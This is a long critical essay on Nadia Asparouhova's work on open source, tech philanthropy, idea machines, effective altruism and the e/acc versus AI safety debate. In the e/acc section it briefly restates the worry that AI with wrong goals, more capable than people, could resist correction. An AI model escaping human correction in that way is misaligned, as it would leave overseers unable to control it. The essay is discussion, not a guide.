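# Nadia Asparouhova's essays on tech philanthropy, idea machines and AI subcultures

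## From open-source software to the giving of the new tech rich

Nadia Asparouhova, formerly Nadia Eghbal, is an independent American writer and researcher. She became known for her studies of open-source software, the freely shared code on which most commercial software depends. Since about 2021 she has studied how people who grew rich in technology use their money and influence, and much of her writing on this concerns a few movements popular among them. One is effective altruism (EA), the effort to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Another is progress studies, the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to speed it up, which the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen began in 2019. A third is AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems.

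Asparouhova has no university post and alternates between company jobs and her own research. *Learning from Open Source Communities*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, traces her path from research for the Ford Foundation to the code-hosting site GitHub, the software lab Protocol Labs and the newsletter company Substack. She models her work on Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities by looking at the one she lived in, and Elinor Ostrom, who visited fisheries and forests to see how people shared them. Asparouhova works in much the same way, mostly by talking to the people involved.

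### Who actually maintains the code

In *Roads and Bridges*, a 2016 report for the Ford Foundation, Asparouhova argued that open-source code is a form of public infrastructure and, like a road, needs maintenance. Her book *Working in Public* (2020) is about the people who maintain it. According to one programmer's review, Scattered Thoughts' *Working in public* (2021), she found that the vast majority of projects are developed by a small core team, not by a crowd of volunteers each fixing a little, as was usually assumed. A much larger community uses the code but contributes little, and outsiders' contributions are typically shallow.

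Her explanation is mostly about the volume of requests for support. In the podcast interview *Nadia Asparouhova on public goods and peer production* (2022), she recalled that early users of open source had to try to solve their own problems before asking for help. Then GitHub made it easy to put code online, and companies began building strangers' projects into their products. A developer who had uploaded something casually could suddenly have many users, all wanting support.

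She made the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Nadia Asparouhova — Tech elites, democracy, open source, & philanthropy* (2022), saying that an apparently grand collective effort often has "just one person behind the curtain". She added that most maintenance is boring and that the person doing it may simply have got stuck with it, so this isn't quite a theory of lone genius. She concluded that projects rarely start without a leader, and that a leader can step back only once an active community exists. She expected crypto organisations that hand everything to the crowd on the first day to learn this from painful experience.

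That lesson reaches further than the evidence from software. A code project has a natural bottleneck, because somebody has to approve each change, and a political or charitable movement has nothing so definite. Her classification of communities is probably the more useful export. She told a16z that the word "members" hides the difference between people who use a thing and people who help make it. Sorting projects by growth in each group gives four types:

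| | High contributor growth | Low contributor growth |
|---|---|---|
| **High user growth** | Federation (Linux, Rust) | Stadium (Babel) |
| **Low user growth** | Club (Astropy) | Toy (small personal projects) |

Most people imagine federations when they think of open source, but only about 3% of projects are federations. In a stadium, one or a few developers work for a large audience. A club is like a hobby group, in which many of the enthusiasts contribute and few outsiders use what they build. Asparouhova later applied the club type to EA.

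### Philanthropy as risk capital

Alongside her software research she ran Helium Grants, a small programme that for two years gave individuals unconditional grants of $1,000 to $5,000, as an experiment in paying quickly and in backing people instead of organisations. She left Substack in 2021 to work on philanthropy, and by March 2022 she had won an Emergent Ventures grant to study technology wealth, according to Thoughts in Between's *Nadia Eghbal* (2022). Cowen runs Emergent Ventures, which started in 2018 with $1 million from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, so the first money for her study of the tech rich came from a programme that one of them had seeded. She has disclosed the grant and says openly that she is not "wealth critical", unlike most people who write on the subject.

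Asparouhova defines philanthropy as risk capital for public goods, just as venture capital is risk capital for private goods. Public goods are things like clean air or open-source code that anyone can use without using them up. A private donor can try something that a government could not easily justify to taxpayers, and if it works, the government or a business may take it over. American public libraries and universities owe a good deal to donors of this kind. She concludes that the kind of good a project provides matters much more than whether it is for-profit or non-profit.

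With this definition, she deliberately excludes much of what people ordinarily call charity, such as food banks. With Patel she went further, saying that philanthropy isn't really about altruism and that she would rather study "the public facing actions of elites". She moves between the two definitions, though they don't quite match. A billionaire who buys a newspaper is certainly acting in public, but it is less clear that the purchase is risk capital for a public good.

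Asparouhova explains billionaires' giving by the cohort in which they made their fortunes, whereas journalists and academics tend to explain it by each person's character. She thinks a new technology or market makes many people rich at about the same time, and that they get rich by betting on something their predecessors had missed. The bet then becomes a shared view of how the world improves, which they carry over into their giving.

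In her account, the rich usually enter public life because their position is threatened, not just because they have money. Texas oil families grew very rich and mostly gave locally. The Koch family did the same for a generation, until the sons turned their father's fortune towards national influence. She borrows the underlying cycle from the economist Carlota Perez, who describes how new technologies go through a speculative frenzy, then a crash or backlash, then a period of institution building. The threat to the startup generation was the tech backlash of the mid-to-late 2010s, when public and political opinion turned against the industry.

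Her early example is Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate whose essay "Wealth" (1889) told other rich men that they had a moral duty to give their fortunes away. Asparouhova reads this as self-protection, because without such a duty people would "knock down the concept of wealth altogether". She also thinks self-made elites need this kind of story more than aristocrats do, because aristocratic families teach their children what privileged people owe society, while the newly rich have nobody to teach them.

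The institutions that followed did not always suit their founders. John D. Rockefeller, she told Patel, wanted a federal charter for a foundation that would last 50 or 100 years. The charter failed, and the state charters that foundations use instead let them exist for ever. Henry Ford pledged stock to the Ford Foundation largely for tax reasons, and after his death it passed to a board whose members he would never have chosen. His grandson eventually resigned from it in frustration. (Asparouhova notes that she has taken Ford Foundation money herself and has no complaint about its views.)

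Congress then tightened the rules with the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which taxed foundations' investment income, barred most dealings between a foundation and its major donors, and led to a minimum yearly payout. A limited liability company (LLC) falls outside those rules. It lacks a foundation's tax advantages, but it can fund companies and individuals as freely as charities. Emerson Collective, the organisation of Laurene Powell Jobs, Steve Jobs's widow, was perhaps the first large example, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose the same form in 2015. Asparouhova hopes the move to LLCs will bring back something like the Gilded Age, when Carnegie and Rockefeller directed their own giving and thought about more than which worthy cause to fund.

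### The Davos elite and the startup elite

In *Out of the valley* (March 2022), Asparouhova described tech as changing from an industry into a system of values. Her fullest account of whose values it was displacing came in *Silicon Valley's Civil War*, published in Tablet Magazine in 2023.

The older group is the Davos elite, which she names after the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets. Its members made their money in finance, consulting and early tech, and were dominant from the late 1990s to the late 2010s. They came to treat social improvement as "a management consulting problem," in which donors look across the whole world, measure results and fund whatever does the most good. The Gates Foundation's work on global health grew out of this approach, and she credits it with reviving malaria research. But she complains that the Davos elite, who thought of themselves as citizens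 of the world, came to pay less attention to America.

The startup elite made its money in the 2010s, when college students could overturn an industry they had no experience in. It learned to look for exceptional talent, ignore credentials and go around institutions. In Tablet, Asparouhova put Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel in this camp, and Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar in the other. She denies that the split is simply between left and right. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, shares the startup camp's principles and calls himself a lifelong Democrat.

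Patel tested the scheme on Jeff Bezos by asking whether he had the finance mentality. Bezos worked at a hedge fund before Amazon, and he chose to sell books after seeing a graph of internet growth and working out what would sell best online. Asparouhova conceded that Bezos was "kind of a weird one". He belonged to the early computing boom, but Amazon's cloud service had also made the startups of the 2010s possible. She still placed him with the startup elite because of how he now behaves. He mocks the mainstream media, criticises Davos-type institutions, and has backed Altos, a longevity research venture that hires leading scientists away from universities at very high salaries.

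Asparouhova's answer is reasonable as a description of Bezos, but it weakens her theory. The theory was supposed to explain how people act in public by how they got rich. Here she uses his public conduct to decide which cohort he belongs to, so the cohort can't then explain that conduct. She also said that Bezos had seen two sets of peers at work and could compare them, which suggests a better version of the theory. If the mechanism is peers rather than the source of the money, a person might well change cohorts in mid-career, and one could check by looking at whom they invest with and hire.

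Bezos isn't the only exception. Andreessen, her leading example of the new elite, co-founded Netscape in the 1990s, so by date he belongs with the early tech pioneers. The Tablet essay places Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, on Omidyar's side of the argument, yet he worked at the payments company PayPal with Thiel and Musk, who ended up in the opposing camp, and all three profited from its sale in 2002. The labels seem to describe two real attitudes among the very rich, but they are a much less reliable guide to who will hold which.

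### Following the money into science

Her two studies of science funding come closest to testing these ideas. For the first, *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021* (March 2022), she gathered examples of science projects from the tech world, looked for when attitudes changed, and interviewed people in the field. She warned that questions about why a culture changed rarely have clear answers, and called the piece a starting point.

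Over the decade people made much the same complaints about science, that grants were slow and peer review rewarded safe ideas, but their solutions changed. Until about 2014 nearly everyone's answer was to start or fund a company. Between 2015 and 2017 people with new fortunes tried philanthropy, each largely alone. Sam Altman gave $10 million to start YC Research, a nonprofit institute, and Zuckerberg and Chan pledged $3 billion over ten years towards curing or managing all diseases. From 2018 funders began to coordinate and fund work jointly. Progress studies helped by giving scattered people a place to find one another and by making the work respectable. One interviewee said that ambitious projects other than startups had been "non-fundable" until a few people "made it cool". The pandemic added urgency, and the crypto boom brought in more donors.

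Asparouhova found that the newer projects shared three values: finding the best individual scientists, getting research into use, and working from outside the universities. She points out that these values rule out approaches another donor might have tried, such as funding more postdoctoral posts or better tools for university labs. This is decent evidence that the way a cohort made its money shapes how it gives.

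The same study gives much less support to the idea that giving is a defence. Zuckerberg and Chan promised 99% of their Facebook shares to philanthropic projects in 2015, the year YC Research began, but Asparouhova dates the backlash from around 2016. She attributes that first wave of giving simply to enough people having sold or floated their companies and having money to give. She mentions tech's changed relationship with mainstream culture only in a list of wider conditions that she sets aside as beyond her scope.

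For *Early stage funding markets for science* (2023), she interviewed funders, programme administrators and grantees during the summer of 2022 and profiled sixteen initiatives, most of them under two years old. She described three ways of paying for research too untested for government agencies:

- Rapid grants, usually under $1 million, with decisions in weeks or a couple of months.
- Scout programmes, in which well-connected people, often scientists, each get a budget (typically $100,000 to $200,000) to recommend grants to others.
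- Focused research organisations, which spend $25 million to $75 million over five to ten years on one defined tool or dataset and then close.

Everybody mentioned Fast Grants as an example, which Collison, Cowen and the scientist Patrick Hsu launched in April 2020 to fund Covid research. It made its first awards within 48 hours and gave out $50 million that year through 260 grants, chosen from 4,000 qualified applications. In its own survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. Several of the programmes had also dropped the requirement that reviewers agree, so a project could win money if one reviewer strongly supported it, even if the others were indifferent. Asparouhova connects this to the startup world's faith in one competent person's judgement.

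Her evidence is clearly biased in favour of the grants, because her interviewees had given, managed or received the money, and people who have just had a grant are likely to speak well of it. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy that supported the study, also funded three of the organisations in it. But she openly acknowledges that the grants were too small to sustain a career and that their long-term results were unknown. The new funders had a few billion dollars between them, compared with more than $100 billion a year in federal research money, so many hoped that government agencies would copy their methods, but nobody she asked had a clear answer about how that would happen.

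Her figures for the sector are also weakest on tech donors, the group most important to her theory. She cites an estimate of $30 billion a year in American science philanthropy, but according to a footnote, this excludes LLCs, the form that tech donors increasingly prefer.

The second study also makes her two elites harder to tell apart. She said in 2022 that scout programmes in philanthropy came out of the EA and rationalist communities, and she told Patel that EA is closer to Wall Street's way of thinking than to the startups'. Gates and Hoffman are among the donors to the Hypothesis Fund, one of the scout programmes she profiles. Donors of any generation can use scouts, so a donor's use of them reveals little about how that donor made their money. This holds even if, as she could fairly argue, the method is a startup invention, since the venture firm Sequoia Capital had popularised it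 among investors from 2009.

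## Idea machines: the 2022 model and what became of its examples

Even if a generation of donors shares a view of how the world improves, somebody still has to turn that view into laboratories, laws or vaccines. Asparouhova, in *Idea machines* (May 2022), described how this happens. An idea machine, in her sense, is a network of thinkers, operators and funders, built around an ideology, that turns ideas into outcomes. (Ben Reinhardt had independently picked the same name for his podcast, *Idea Machines*, on which she appeared as a guest.)

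### How the parts fit together

An idea machine starts with an ideology distinctive enough to spread and draw people into a community. The members trade ideas and eventually settle on an agenda, a plan for putting the ideology into practice. Without one, Asparouhova says, they are just a group of like-minded people. One or more major funders then pay for the agenda and often contribute practical skills. Some members become scene builders, who keep the community going, develop the agenda and recruit. Others become operators, who run the projects that lead to outcomes, which are the purpose of the idea machine. Either group may set up support organisations to strengthen the community's values and working practices.

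EA is her worked example. Its ideology draws on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, and on rationalism, here meaning an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning. Its community formed at Oxford University and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Oxford's Centre for Effective Altruism strengthened it.

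Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, brought large sums to EA in the early 2010s. Tuna had read *The Life You Can Save*, by the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, and the couple became involved after meeting Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

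Asparouhova admired how easily a newcomer to EA could find something to do. The options ranged from donating part of a salary to founding an organisation that worked on one of EA's causes.

She distinguishes idea machines from movements, which aim at one specific outcome and wind down if they achieve it. Her examples of movements are climate activism and YIMBYism (from "yes in my back yard"), the campaign to build more housing. A paradigm shift, such as the attempt to rebuild the internet on crypto, is too broad and leaderless to be an idea machine. She counts Jeff Bezos's and Elon Musk's philanthropic gifts as personal giving because, although both men have devoted followings, she saw no idea machine around either of them "yet".

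An idea machine can, however, adopt a movement and speed it up, as seems to have happened with housing. Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says it was the first major funder of the YIMBY movement and credits its grantees with leading the way to recent housing reforms in New York and California.

### Why have more than one?

The essay was largely a complaint that public-spirited ideas had too few sources of support. Until recently, Asparouhova wrote, people with such an idea that wasn't a startup had to interest the EA community or, as the old joke went, "convince Peter Thiel to fund it". Metascience, the study of how to improve science, had a community but no money, and it made little progress until Schmidt Futures and progress studies took it up. Advocates of charter cities, new cities with their own rules, failed to win over EA and spent years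 without an established source of support.

Asparouhova thinks of philanthropy as a marketplace of ideas, like startups or the press. She sees no reason why there should be one correct approach to giving, since nobody believes there is one correct startup. Taken literally, she says, EA implies that complex social problems are "a finite, solvable game". She also borrows a distinction from Peter Frumkin, a scholar of philanthropy, between the instrumental value of giving (what it achieves) and its expressive value (how it lets donors show what they care about). If she gave wherever GiveWell told her to, she would give up the expressive value and "might as well just pay more taxes".

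In EA's best reply, Coefficient Giving concedes much of this. It calls the plurality of approaches "in many ways welcome", but argues that causes differ vastly in how much good a dollar can do. Its main example is lead poisoning, which contributes to about a million deaths a year, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis. Until recently, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. Yet lead poisoning can be cheap to reduce. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after researchers found lead in turmeric and the food safety authority acted.

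I think this exposes a real weakness in the comparison with startups.

A startup whose product nobody wants runs out of money, and investors who choose well have more to invest next time. Philanthropy has no such mechanism, as Coefficient Giving points out, so donors can overlook a problem like lead exposure for decades without facing any consequences. More funders with a wider range of ideologies might find such a problem, but they would be under no pressure to do so.

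Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, debated Jason Crawford of the progress movement by email in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* She estimated that for every dollar that goes elsewhere instead of to GiveWell's top charities, roughly one three-thousandth of a life is lost.

Asparouhova's point about expression is partly right. People who pay for a park because they love their home town aren't making a mistake, and many EAs would agree. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky advises donors to buy warm feelings and good results separately. Asparouhova also accepts that there are better and worse ways to carry out a given project. She and EAs disagree over whether anyone can rank the aims themselves, such as saving a child's life and building a new physics laboratory. EAs argue that donors make such comparisons whenever they choose a cause and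 should make them deliberately, an argument Asparouhova doesn't really answer.

### Finance, philosophy and Sam Bankman-Fried

In a footnote, Asparouhova traces effective altruism's obsession with outcomes to a wave of philanthropy that began among management consultants and investment bankers in the 1990s. In her view, this makes EA "genetically more similar to McKinsey" than to tech, which places it in the group she describes as the Davos elite.

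She applied the same reasoning to Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor whose crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Soon afterwards, she told Patel that Bankman-Fried was inextricably tied to utilitarianism. Given EA's closeness to Wall Street, she therefore placed him "squarely in the finance crowd", although most people associated him with crypto.

His biography supports her account, since he had traded at the Wall Street firm Jane Street before going into crypto. GiveWell's history does too. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) note in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that its founders came from a hedge fund. But one of their interviewees went on to list EA founders from other backgrounds: the philosophers who started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, and Yudkowsky, who had dropped out of high school. Collier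 likewise describes separate strands in Oxford, GiveWell and the AI debates that were all active by about 2009 and have never fully merged. The fortune that turned EA into an idea machine came from Facebook.

The finance lineage thus fits GiveWell well, Oxford rather badly and AI safety hardly at all. Taillandier and colleagues also found two opposing ideals of philanthropy within EA. Supporters of the technocratic ideal expect technology to bring steady moral progress, while supporters of the decentralised ideal hope for disruptive breakthroughs and would fit in well with Asparouhova's startup elite.

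### Machines with missing parts

Asparouhova defines an idea machine as containing "all the parts needed to turn ideas into outcomes". She then lists six emerging examples, and by her own assessment the three that she examines most closely are all missing something:

| Example | What it had in 2022 | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Progress studies | A philosophy, a community and its first support organisations | An agenda and operating projects, except for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank |
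| Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | An agenda, money and excellent infrastructure | Much of a philosophy or community |
| "It's Time to Build", Marc Andreessen's 2020 call for more building | An ideology and money | A clear agenda, a visible community and, with few exceptions, scene builders and support organisations |

The others were Bankman-Fried's Future Fund; a set of crypto projects for funding public goods; and Bentoism, a philosophy promoted by the entrepreneur Yancey Strickler.

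Asparouhova says she chose examples at different stages to show that they have a similar shape. That is a fair reason to include progress studies, a young community that might still develop an agenda. It is a weaker reason to include "It's Time to Build", which seemed to fund only startups. She asks why this isn't simply a venture capital firm, and admits that the answer is "hard to explain by pointing at anything specific". She relies on Andreessen's "builder" ideology, which she thinks came before his role as an investor. But Musk also has an ideology, and she leaves him out. One early reader also found it hard to see how an organisation like Schmidt Futures could be an idea machine by itself.

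The model is more useful as a checklist for a group that wants to get something done, which is how Crawford, the founder of Roots of Progress, used it. His organisation was one of the support organisations she mentioned. A few weeks before the essay came out, he told her that he wasn't very interested in a top-down agenda for progress studies, because he feared it would constrain creativity if it became too institutionalised. After reading the essay he accepted the idea, as long as people saw the agenda as inspiring rather than constraining. He planned to start identifying and prioritising causes, which is more or less what EA does.

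Other members of the movement soon saw that an agenda specific enough to achieve much would drive some people away, because obvious candidates such as housing and nuclear power are political fights. In the later debate with Collier, Crawford still described the movement as a collection of clusters, including libertarian-leaning advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning supporters of "American dynamism". They shared a belief in science, technology and growth, but agreed less on the moral reasons for it.

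### What became of the examples

The Future Fund failed first. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's team resigned in an open letter, saying they were "devastated" that many promised grants would probably go unpaid (Fortune, 2022). Some grantees never got their money, and others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters reporting. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

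Asparouhova had called the fund "EA (SBF's Version)". It could draw on EA's ideology, community and operators, but they could not save it once its main funder was gone. She told Patel that this was the risk of relying on one person's money. She also predicted in that interview that EA would keep going even if all its leaders disappeared, because it had enough true believers. EA did survive, but it is hard to know how much of that was due to the believers, because it also still had Moskovitz and Tuna, who had given away more than $4 billion with Open Philanthropy's help by late 2025.

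Schmidt Futures broke up more gently. Its chief executive left in August 2023 to start a charitable venture with seed money from the Schmidts, according to Axios' *First look* (2023). Schmidt Futures' core science work became a separate charity, Schmidt Sciences. Former staff members Tom Kalil and Kumar Garg founded Renaissance Philanthropy in 2024, also with early support from the Schmidts. It mobilised more than $533 million in its first two years. Convergent Research, which Asparouhova had cited as a product of Schmidt Futures, had launched 15 focused research organisations by 2026.

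The organisation did a lot with little philosophy or community, which counts against her view that ideology holds these networks together. The Schmidts' money and a group of experienced staff seem to have been enough. This case and the Future Fund suggest that the funder matters more than her model implies, though two cases can't settle the question.

Asparouhova saw American Dynamism, an investment programme at Andreessen's firm, as a step towards an agenda for "It's Time to Build". Crawford describes its supporters as one cluster within the progress movement, so the two examples now look less separate than they did on her list.

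In late 2022 she told Patel that progress studies was probably the largest growing contender to EA, and she named the new right as another. Progress studies did attract money, some of it from funders that also supported EA. According to its EA Forum entry, Schmidt Futures funded organisations "in the effective altruism community", including the Institute for Progress. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder, launched a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund to accelerate economic growth and scientific and technological progress, which are essentially the aims of progress studies.

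This doesn't fit well with Asparouhova's forecast that more wealth, spread among more kinds of people, would bring more idea machines. Much of what happened is closer to one of her footnotes, where she suggested that EA might lend its infrastructure to "multiple branches, or denominations". Coefficient Giving has turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join, and its announcement of its new name never mentions effective altruism. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million through Coefficient Giving in 2024, and more than twice as much in the first part of 2025.

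She also predicted that EA would remain a "club", which keeps its members but gains few new ones. She expected it to keep growing but never become the dominant narrative, because it is "so morally opinionated". It isn't dominant. By Coefficient Giving's count, only a quarter of the richest billionaires in America have given as much as 5% of their fortunes to any cause. The claim about membership is harder to test, partly because "members" could mean users or contributors, as in open source. Many people give to GiveWell's recommended charities without joining anything. If they count as users, EA looks at least as much like her "stadium", in which a few people produce something for a large audience, as it does a club.

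### The Anthropic fortunes

New AI wealth offers a much larger test of her forecast, though Asparouhova did not propose it. When the AI company Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it confirmed that its seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. At the November offering price, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That is more than 25 times what Moskovitz and Tuna had given with Open Philanthropy's help.

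So far the pledges involve a great deal of money but no agreed agenda. According to the filing, they are voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom. In Asparouhova's terms, this is still personal giving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has justified it by warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". This resembles the self-protective motive she found in Carnegie.

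The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a separate Public Benefit Fund. The fund is an LLC, the legal form Asparouhova had noticed tech donors adopting. It could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but it has no timetable for doing so either.

Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to EA, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026). If most of the money goes to EA's usual causes, such as AI safety and global health, one of the largest new fortunes in tech will have enlarged an existing idea machine, and Asparouhova's forecast will have been wrong in a very important case.

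Anthropic's employees may give Asparouhova's expectation of more kinds of donors a better chance of coming true. She had named employee shares as a reason for it, and about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the company's donation programme. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. The employees could spread the money among many causes or give mostly to the same few. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

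## Accelerationists and AI safety: the 2024 essay and later events

AI safety, which may receive a good share of the Anthropic money, first appeared in Asparouhova's work as a comparison with climate change. In *Mapping out the tribes of climate* (2022), she sorted people who care about the climate into groups with different values, from "energy maximalists", who want cheap and abundant power, to "doomers", who have lost hope. In an addendum, she described "doomer industries", pools of talent that form around a perceived threat to civilisation. Her examples included AI safety, biosecurity, misinformation and population decline.

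People in these industries believe in a disaster that has no exact form or date. They work close to a commercial opportunity, so they can earn a good salary while trying to save the world, which people who work on global poverty can rarely do. Their subjects also offer plenty to theorise about, which attracts journalists and, in turn, more talent and money.

When Patel asked her about this in December 2022, she suggested that talented people once found a shared purpose in the world wars and the Cold War, and have had to look for one elsewhere since. She wasn't very confident in this theory, and admitted that it didn't explain why doomer industries had grown so much in the previous five years or so. It also doesn't help tell a real danger from an imagined one, since the Cold War gave people a purpose and the danger from nuclear weapons was real.

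She thought people identified AI safety too narrowly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, whose outlook she compared to that of the climate doomers. She declined to predict which groups would form around AI, which was "still a big mystery box" to her, but she expected more philosophies to appear as more people used it. This forecast has held up well. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes many competing ideologies instead of two opposing sides.

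Another of her guesses has held up poorly. She noticed that people expected both the climate and the AI apocalypse in roughly 30 years, and suspected that this was psychologically convenient, because a date only ten years away would invite doubt and require immediate action. But by July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs were warning that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and asking for action, in an open letter reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

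### An ideology for frustrated engineers

Asparouhova's main essay on AI, *Tech Strikes Back*, appeared in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis. It is mostly about AI safety's opponents, the effective accelerationists, who want faster technological development and think fear is holding it back. Their name, usually shortened to e/acc, is a jab at effective altruism.

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022. He said he had wanted to "make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". The movement had grown out of late-night Twitter voice chats early in the pandemic, among people who mostly worked at Big Tech companies and found their employers timid. They used pseudonyms so they could complain without getting into trouble at work. Jezos, a theoretical physicist by training, had left a machine-learning job after three years, moved back in with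 his parents and bought $100,000 worth of computer chips to start a company. In December 2023, Forbes identified him against his will as Guillaume Verdon.

Richer people soon took an interest. Marc Andreessen called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist" in a March 2023 discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, though he wasn't sure he counted as a full effective accelerationist. DT Next's *The Automation Race* describes a party called "Keep AI Open" as the movement's public debut. The crowd danced under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die", and the DJ was the musician Grimes, who had warned e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out".

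The founders' case is stranger than Asparouhova's account of it. In July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the idea that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more energy, with life, intelligence and capitalism as examples. They argue that a free market will find better uses for a new technology than any planner could, because competing firms try many things at once, and that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing this variety.

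That last argument is a familiar one about markets and doesn't depend on the physics. The physics is supposed to provide a moral direction, which the founders call the "will of the universe". One reader objected that a doctor could use the same reasoning to justify leaving a cancer patient untreated, since the nutrients in the patient's body would feed new life.

Asparouhova stresses that the founders don't advocate ignoring risks. She quotes bayeslord's complaint about people who say that e/acc opposes work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend: "On the contrary, we think reliability engineering is valuable work." But reliability engineering normally means making a product do its job without breaking down, while many AI safety researchers fear a system that pursues the wrong goal extremely well. Asparouhova also doesn't mention that the founders, in their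 notes, profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". To somebody worried that machines might replace humanity, that matters much more than a general statement of support for alignment.

### Why did AI's own developers sound the alarm?

Asparouhova thinks e/acc is a reaction to something historically odd, and she returns to Carlota Perez's cycle of frenzy, crash and institution building to show this. Before the frenzy, technologists see the potential of a breakthrough that most people have overlooked, and spend decades building on it until investors take over.

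In the essay's account, technologists normally advocate for new technology, and other people raise objections later. Open-source programmers, for example, fought for the right to share code without restrictions. With AI, some technologists skipped the advocacy and became "proactively cautious about their own power before any demonstrable harm has been done".

Her evidence is two public statements from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs didn't pause quickly. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement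 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

Signatories of the March letter argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including the labs, could understand or reliably control. They wanted time to develop safety rules and outside oversight. On this view, it makes little sense to wait for demonstrable harm, because a carmaker can recall a faulty model, but people may be unable to correct an AI system that has the wrong goals and is more capable than they are. Someone can accept this argument while thinking disaster unlikely, as long as they think it is possible and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it.

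Asparouhova looks instead for motives. Large labs may be courting regulators after seeing how badly brash social media executives fared. Technical people may like turning social problems into formal ones, and so become absorbed in calculating risks and designing governance schemes. Or the industry may want to feel important during a slump, and a need for government regulation would suggest that its technology matters.

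She offers these as possibilities, with little evidence. More importantly, they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A lab that wants to please regulators can still be right about the risks. Yet she calls the alarm a "moral panic" and the change of mood that e/acc represents "long overdue", and those judgements depend on the danger being exaggerated. Critics can question e/acc's motives in the same way. The writer Molly White, in *Effective obfuscation*, dismisses both EA and e/acc as "a thin philosophical veneer" on the tech industry's old impulses.

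The timing is also a problem for her argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so he had no lab to protect from regulators, and startups were booming, so he didn't need consolation for a slump.

AI developers were also not the first to urge restraint on their own work. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. In February 1975, scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the research could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. Asparouhova calls AI "a rare domain",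 which allows for an exception or two. Berg and his colleagues were also mostly academics, and the biotech industry hardly existed. Her claim would be easier to defend if it covered only people who run companies and stand to make fortunes from the technology they are warning about. Still, Asilomar shows that caution before any harm has occurred is not by itself a sign of panic.

### Optimists with and without a plan

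Her explanation of e/acc is more convincing. As she tells it, the tech industry was used to being loved, but after the 2016 election it was blamed for years for political division, loneliness and much else. Many technologists became ashamed of their work, and e/acc offered them a way to be proud of it again.

She adds that the industry had partly earned the backlash, and explains why with a distinction from Peter Thiel's 2014 book *Zero to One*. A definite optimist has a vision of a better future and works out how to reach it. An indefinite optimist expects things to get better without knowing how, and so "sees no reason to design" the future in any detail. Asparouhova thinks the startup boom was full of indefinite optimism. Founders copied one another's business models and applied software to industries they didn't understand. In 2013 a programmer in New York offered a homeless man either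 $100 or coding lessons and a laptop. The man chose the lessons and the two built a ridesharing app, but two years later he was still homeless and had stopped coding.

In her view, the groups that emerged from the backlash are more definite. She contrasts GrowSF, a political action committee founded by tech workers in San Francisco, with Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent that promised Toronto a district full of sensors and touchscreens and never built it. GrowSF supports homeless shelters, subway tunnels and bike lanes, and tries to elect politicians who will deliver them.

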